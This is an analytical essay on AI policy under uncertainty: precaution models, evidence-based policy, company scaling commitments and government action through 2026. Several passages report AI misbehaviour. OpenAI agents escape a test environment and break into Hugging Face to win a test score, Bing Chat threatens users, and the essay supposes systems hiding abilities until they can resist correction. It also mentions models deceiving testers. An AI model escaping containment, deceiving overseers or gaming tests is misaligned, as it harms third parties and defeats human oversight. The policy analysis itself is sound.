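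The prospect of better science also affects how careful a society should be in the meantime. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model people who consume a product in two periods without knowing how toxic it is. The harm comes in the second period and is proportional to the amount they have built up. Between the periods, scientists learn something about the toxicity. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies with the same initial beliefs, one of which expects to learn more, and ask which should consume less at the start.

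Expecting better information has two opposing effects on how much a society consumes today. The society can adjust its consumption more precisely later, so it expects to be better off and can consume more now. But it will also consume heavily after reassuring news and cut back sharply after bad news, which makes its future less certain, and cautious people prepare for an uncertain future by consuming less today.

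The second effect is stronger only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion is how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence is how strongly an uncertain future makes them save. If v is the utility people get from consumption, the condition is

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

In the standard case, a society that expects to learn more should consume less now only if θ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, is below 1. If θ is exactly 1, expecting to learn more makes no difference, and if it is above 1, the society should consume more now. Published estimates of θ range from 0.1 to 100, so they don't settle which case applies. Jones's model of AI and extinction gives the more cautious answers when θ is 2, but in the model of Gollier and colleagues, expecting to learn more is a reason to be less cautious at that value.

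Irreversibility gives people an additional reason to hold back, because they can't remove what has already built up. In a numerical example with θ = 0.5, better information cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if the build-up is irreversible. With θ = 2, the two effects oppose each other, and more information can raise or lower consumption.

The result concerns whether future knowledge strengthens the case for precaution, not whether precaution is worthwhile. It still counts against the view that scientific uncertainty automatically justifies acting early. In a later book chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis".

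### Adopting a technology gradually

Society can wait for more evidence while still making some use of the technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should switch to a technology that raises growth but might cause a disaster. They divide the economy into many sectors, each using either the old technology or the new one. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Society learns over time, because each year without a disaster is evidence that one isn't coming.

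The best policy is to start with the sectors where misuse would do the least harm and add others as confidence grows. In one example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop, and the damage in each would be one to five times what the sector produces. Learning is slow under these assumptions, because even after 20 years without a disaster, there is still about an 8% chance that the technology is disastrous. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

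If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This result, the most surprising in the paper, has two causes. A technology that improves faster also becomes more dangerous faster. And when growth is high, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. If the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner.

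Without regulation, companies adopt transformative AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. A social media company might profit from AI that floods the public with false stories, even though the damage to democracy is large. A tax set for each sector could correct both problems, but setting it would require detailed knowledge of the harms. A simpler policy is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record elsewhere.

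Factories took about 40 years to make good use of electricity. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will also spread slowly, businesses may adopt it nearly as slowly as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, even without regulation. But slow adoption by businesses would not ensure that the safest uses came first, and it would not slow down criminals.

The 40- and 60-year figures depend on numbers that Acemoglu and Lensman chose for illustration, and they stress how uncertain such numbers are. They require growth to stay below their 4% discount rate, so their calculation doesn't cover the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. If society learns mainly through use, trying AI in a few sectors early becomes more attractive. Their calculation leaves out rules that prevent misuse, and such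 rules could make faster adoption the better choice.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Radical Optionality* applies this to AI. A government that acts early may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules, but if it waits too long, it may no longer have much influence.

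In the two-period example, the dilemma means that e′ falls while the evidence improves, so it can be best to wait for some of the evidence but not all of it. Suppose that waiting one year reveals half of real dangers and leaves e′ at 0.18, waiting two years reveals 90% and leaves it at 0.15, and waiting four years reveals all of them and leaves it at 0.08. The average gains are 0.85, 1.26 and 0.7, compared with 1 for acting immediately, so the government should wait two years. In practice, nobody knows how fast e′ is falling or how fast the evidence is improving.

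Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct after finding a mistake. *Radical Optionality* similarly recommends that governments now build the capacity to regulate AI, whether or not transformative AI turns out well.

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if AI's abilities improve suddenly. The panel thought it might help to have early-warning systems and to require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

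### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Many researchers and politicians want strong evidence of harm before governments adopt strong rules. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, argued that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. They wanted researchers to measure AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with search engines and ordinary software. They also wanted a plan for which policies would suit which circumstances. In 2025, a larger group published a version in *Science* and argued that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it.

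The case for waiting is stronger when measures are expensive and hard to reverse, because waiting keeps other options open. Asking about marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what already exists, also helps avoid overestimating how much harm a measure would prevent. If a chatbot gives someone instructions that any library could provide, banning the chatbot prevents little harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding too much evidence can prevent people from collecting it. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise engineers to be careful about recording dangers, because opponents can use the documents against the company in court.

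Casper and colleagues add that a good record can be misleading when failures are rare and severe. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount warnings. Some harms are also harder to study than others. A model's subtler biases, for example, are much harder to measure than its openly prejudiced statements, which researchers can count.

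Casper and colleagues' most serious charge is that industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties, not disclosed in the article, to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the companies.

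Undisclosed interests are a reason to read the article more critically, but they don't refute its argument. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry's defenders were resisting strong evidence. The evidence for an AI catastrophe is much weaker. Gollier and Treich's *Precautionary principle* warns that interested groups may exploit a lack of evidence, but also that politicians can misuse precaution for demagogy or to protect domestic firms.

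More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish in their reply between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these produce the missing information. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, commissioning independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

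The two-period example gives a rough value for such rules. If waiting reveals only half of real dangers, the government does best to act now, for a gain of 1. If process rules raised that share to 90%, waiting would gain 1.26. The rules would then be worth having if they cost less than 0.26, about a quarter of the cost of the main measure. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of registration practically negligible and note that the leading companies have already promised to assess risks. Some companies fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

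The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors demand a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy. They also favour incident reporting and a registry, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group doesn't say what regulators should do about either. The two groups disagree mainly about licences, bans and enforced pauses. Process rules such as incident reporting can't replace those measures if the danger arrives before the information.

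### Does the evidence arrive in time?

Some tests of AI progress, including FrontierMath and METR's time-horizon tasks, are becoming too easy for new models. A test that every new model passes can't show whether the latest one is slightly better than the last or far better. Surveys are slow. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the results of its latest one, long enough for AI's time horizon to double about five times at the recent pace.

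Evidence can also become harder to collect as a technology spreads. METR's second trial of programmers gave unreliable results partly because many of them no longer wanted to work without AI. Researchers have to measure how people perform without a tool before everyone depends on it.

Other evidence exists, but companies hold it. Anthropic redacted METR's report on the company, so outsiders can't check much of it. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion, quoted in Mother Jones, says the report "is missing too much", while Cotra, who is far more worried, wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Both sides would therefore gain from disclosure, but groups like METR get access only on the companies' terms.

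Whether waiting is reasonable also depends on the kind of harm. Job losses show up in monthly statistics while most people are still employed, and governments can respond with benefits and retraining even if they are a year late. Small cyberattacks usually come before large ones. OpenAI's agents did limited damage when they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, but the break-in publicly demonstrated that models may pursue a high test score against their designers' wishes.

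A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction might give no warning. Waiting for proof would then amount to deciding not to act. But anyone could make the same argument about an imaginary danger, so we also need some independent reason to think this one is real. Experiments in which models deceive their testers can provide part of that reason, and researchers can run them before a system is powerful enough to do serious harm.

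## What have governments and companies done while the forecasts were in dispute?

A company that can't tell how close a danger is can still decide in advance what it will do if the danger appears. Such a conditional commitment specifies a capability, a test for it and the measure that follows if the test finds it. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, presents this as a compromise between people who expect dangerous AI soon and people who don't. The first group can expect strong safeguards soon, while the second can expect the commitment to require little beyond testing.

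Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. His main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal test would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, and compare them with amateurs who had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so testers sometimes set laboratory tasks with harmless organisms, but usually they ask the model questions about biology. A model that answers badly is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. If the model has the capability, the developer must make sure users can't extract weapons advice and terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that can't do this shouldn't release the model or even store it.

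Preparing a measure in advance makes it more likely to work if it is adopted late. In the earlier two-period example, waiting was better than acting now only if evidence appeared in time in at least 71% of the cases where the danger was real. A conditional commitment works only if the test detects the danger and the company keeps its word. If each happens 80% of the time, independently, both happen 64% of the time, which is below the 71% threshold.

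### From trigger to safeguard

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to its new model Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3. Its policy required the stricter safeguards whenever it could not show that a model was far enough below that threshold.

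Anthropic installed classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that would help with such weapons. It also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. The company used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's computers. The weights are a very large file, so limiting the speed gives security staff time to notice a theft.

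Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks the company would not have built such strong defences without the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

Anthropic also removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released the model and had to meet that standard, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but the timing gave critics grounds for suspicion. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

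### Triggers that nobody can measure

Nine months later, Anthropic still couldn't tell whether the danger from weapons advice was high, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions well may still be little help to an amateur in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

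A company can respond to this uncertainty by being cautious, as Anthropic did, but persuading others with it is much harder. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and rivals to act, but it could only report that it wasn't sure.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been even less stable. In 2025 the company had two, one for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for AI that dramatically accelerated progress. In February 2026 it replaced them with a single threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated the threshold again by August.

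METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled resembles the February threshold, but METR used a more recent baseline than 2018–2024 and credited AI with only part of the acceleration, so people who accept its figure could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November.

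### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of the policy replaces that general commitment with a promise to delay highly capable models in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals but can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant rivals can make such a case and Anthropic hasn't matched their safety measures.

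The company kept its existing safeguards but moved some stricter ones, such as protecting models from theft by governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Some safeguards were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

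In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would badly damage the company and bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. Any company that runs its own tests faces this pressure, which grows as the promised measure becomes more burdensome.

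Many critics accept that the old promise was unworkable but think Anthropic should answer for making it. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects their evidence. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic once told a doubter that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused him of not reading the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People relied on such assurances when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there. Hubinger replies that he was describing where the lines were and had not promised that they would never move.

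The old policy had an escape clause, which in the first version covered only an extreme emergency. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. Zvi points out that under the new policy Anthropic may cross a threshold before anyone else does. The revision therefore changes the old rule rather than just clarifying it.

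Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later warmed to it, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The first results are modest. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic itself judged that the system met the goal.

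### What governments waited for

The best-known early call for governments to act was an open letter published in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company later that year. No major laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a pause.

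No catastrophe followed, so sceptics can fairly call the proposed trigger premature. The signatories also wanted to use the six months to write shared safety rules and start building systems of regulation, and much of that work was still undone in 2026. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argues that a short pause would have achieved little by itself but made later pauses more likely.

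**California** rejected a strong law and then passed a narrower one. In 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

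Both laws mostly regulate procedure and build on the companies' voluntary policies. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its published framework, but companies write these frameworks themselves, so they have a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate framework for legal compliance. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) quotes a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin calls this framework weaker than the company's main policy and says it contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Amodei replied with a list that included Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its decision to delay its Mythos model.

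**The European Union** acted early. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft focused on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of those models began to apply in August 2025. The duties for high-risk uses, which came from the original draft, were due to follow in August 2026. The EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

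**The United Kingdom** has gathered evidence without legislating. In 2024 the government said it would introduce requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it has deferred the bill. Its AI Security Institute tests models from the leading companies, so British officials may learn about a danger early, but they have no specific power to stop a release.

**The US federal government** has moved away from binding rules. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. People on both sides of the AI debate support transparency and auditing, but Kapoor and Narayanan complained in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on these.

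In September 2026, the White House announced a voluntary accord with six companies covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, which are not legally binding because the accord is voluntary. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027. Board committees will also "aim" to review compliance by then (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

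Congress could still replace this patchwork. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in the autumn, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Zvi thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

### A break-in and two slowdowns

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test, after escaping the test environment.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that another model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Astra had not taken part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the break-in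 and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its controls. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This threshold is easier to test than the one for biological weapons, because researchers can let a model attack copies of real software and count how often it succeeds. The finding triggered safeguards within weeks.

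OpenAI released Astra that same month. The framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if safeguards reduced the risk to "High" or below. By the time a model reached Critical, the rule had changed to require stronger safeguards during development and before release. In August the company was already rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). New evidence is a good reason to rewrite a safety policy, but a company that does so just as a model reaches the highest level can also choose what that level will require.

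In September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking AI companies to coordinate on slower progress and to let outside evaluators work inside them. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was also part of the campaign to slow down. Anthropic went ahead without waiting for rivals to accept the evaluators. By November, according to Mother Jones, it had said it was giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. The magazine adds that the arrangement still gives them far less independence than bank examiners have.

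On 30 November Amodei announced a slowdown of his own. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He also called for a law allowing regulators to block the training or release of a model whose risks they judged unacceptable.

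The two slowdowns complicate the argument over Anthropic's revised policy. Karnofsky wrote in February that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI did slow Astra because its policy required it, though only for weeks. Anthropic's delay was longer, at least six weeks, but it came after the company dropped its general promise to pause. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Zvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost, and six weeks is a borderline case.

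### How each side used the events

People who favour precaution see the break-in as evidence of the danger of waiting, because OpenAI strengthened its containment only after its agents had attacked another company. Miotti calls such an event a "warning shot". People who prefer to wait for evidence can answer that the damage was small, that OpenAI changed its training within about a month, and that six companies had signed an accord by the end of September. Gebru and Bender reject both interpretations and blame poor security.

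Politicians may have responded more to publicity than to evidence. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in and its concerns about Astra by August, but the Prospect essay traces September's "political scrambling" to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. This order of events does not fully support the claim that institutions respond once there is evidence.

### Was late action possible, and was early action well aimed?

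The companies could still act late in these cases because they controlled their own models. OpenAI could hold Astra back while it added safeguards, and its agents had left evidence that investigators could find. Neither case shows what would happen if a system hid its abilities until it could resist correction.

Governments acted more slowly than companies. The first date in the White House accord comes more than five months after the break-in. At the recent pace, AI's time horizon grows by a factor of about 2.5 in that time.

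Early action has a mixed record. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, which turned out not to be dangerous enough to justify an emergency halt. The EU's first draft focused on hiring and credit, while the most alarming events of 2026 involved general-purpose agents. SB 1047 was better targeted because it covered the largest models and imposed duties before both training and release. Newsom had warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous, but the Hugging Face agents and Astra came from one of the richest developers. It is still unclear whether the bill would have prevented the break-in, because its strictest provisions concerned far greater harm.

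Rules on disclosure and incident reporting require less foresight, because they are useful whether the first serious danger comes from biology, hacking or something else. But these rules alone can't stop a dangerous model. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
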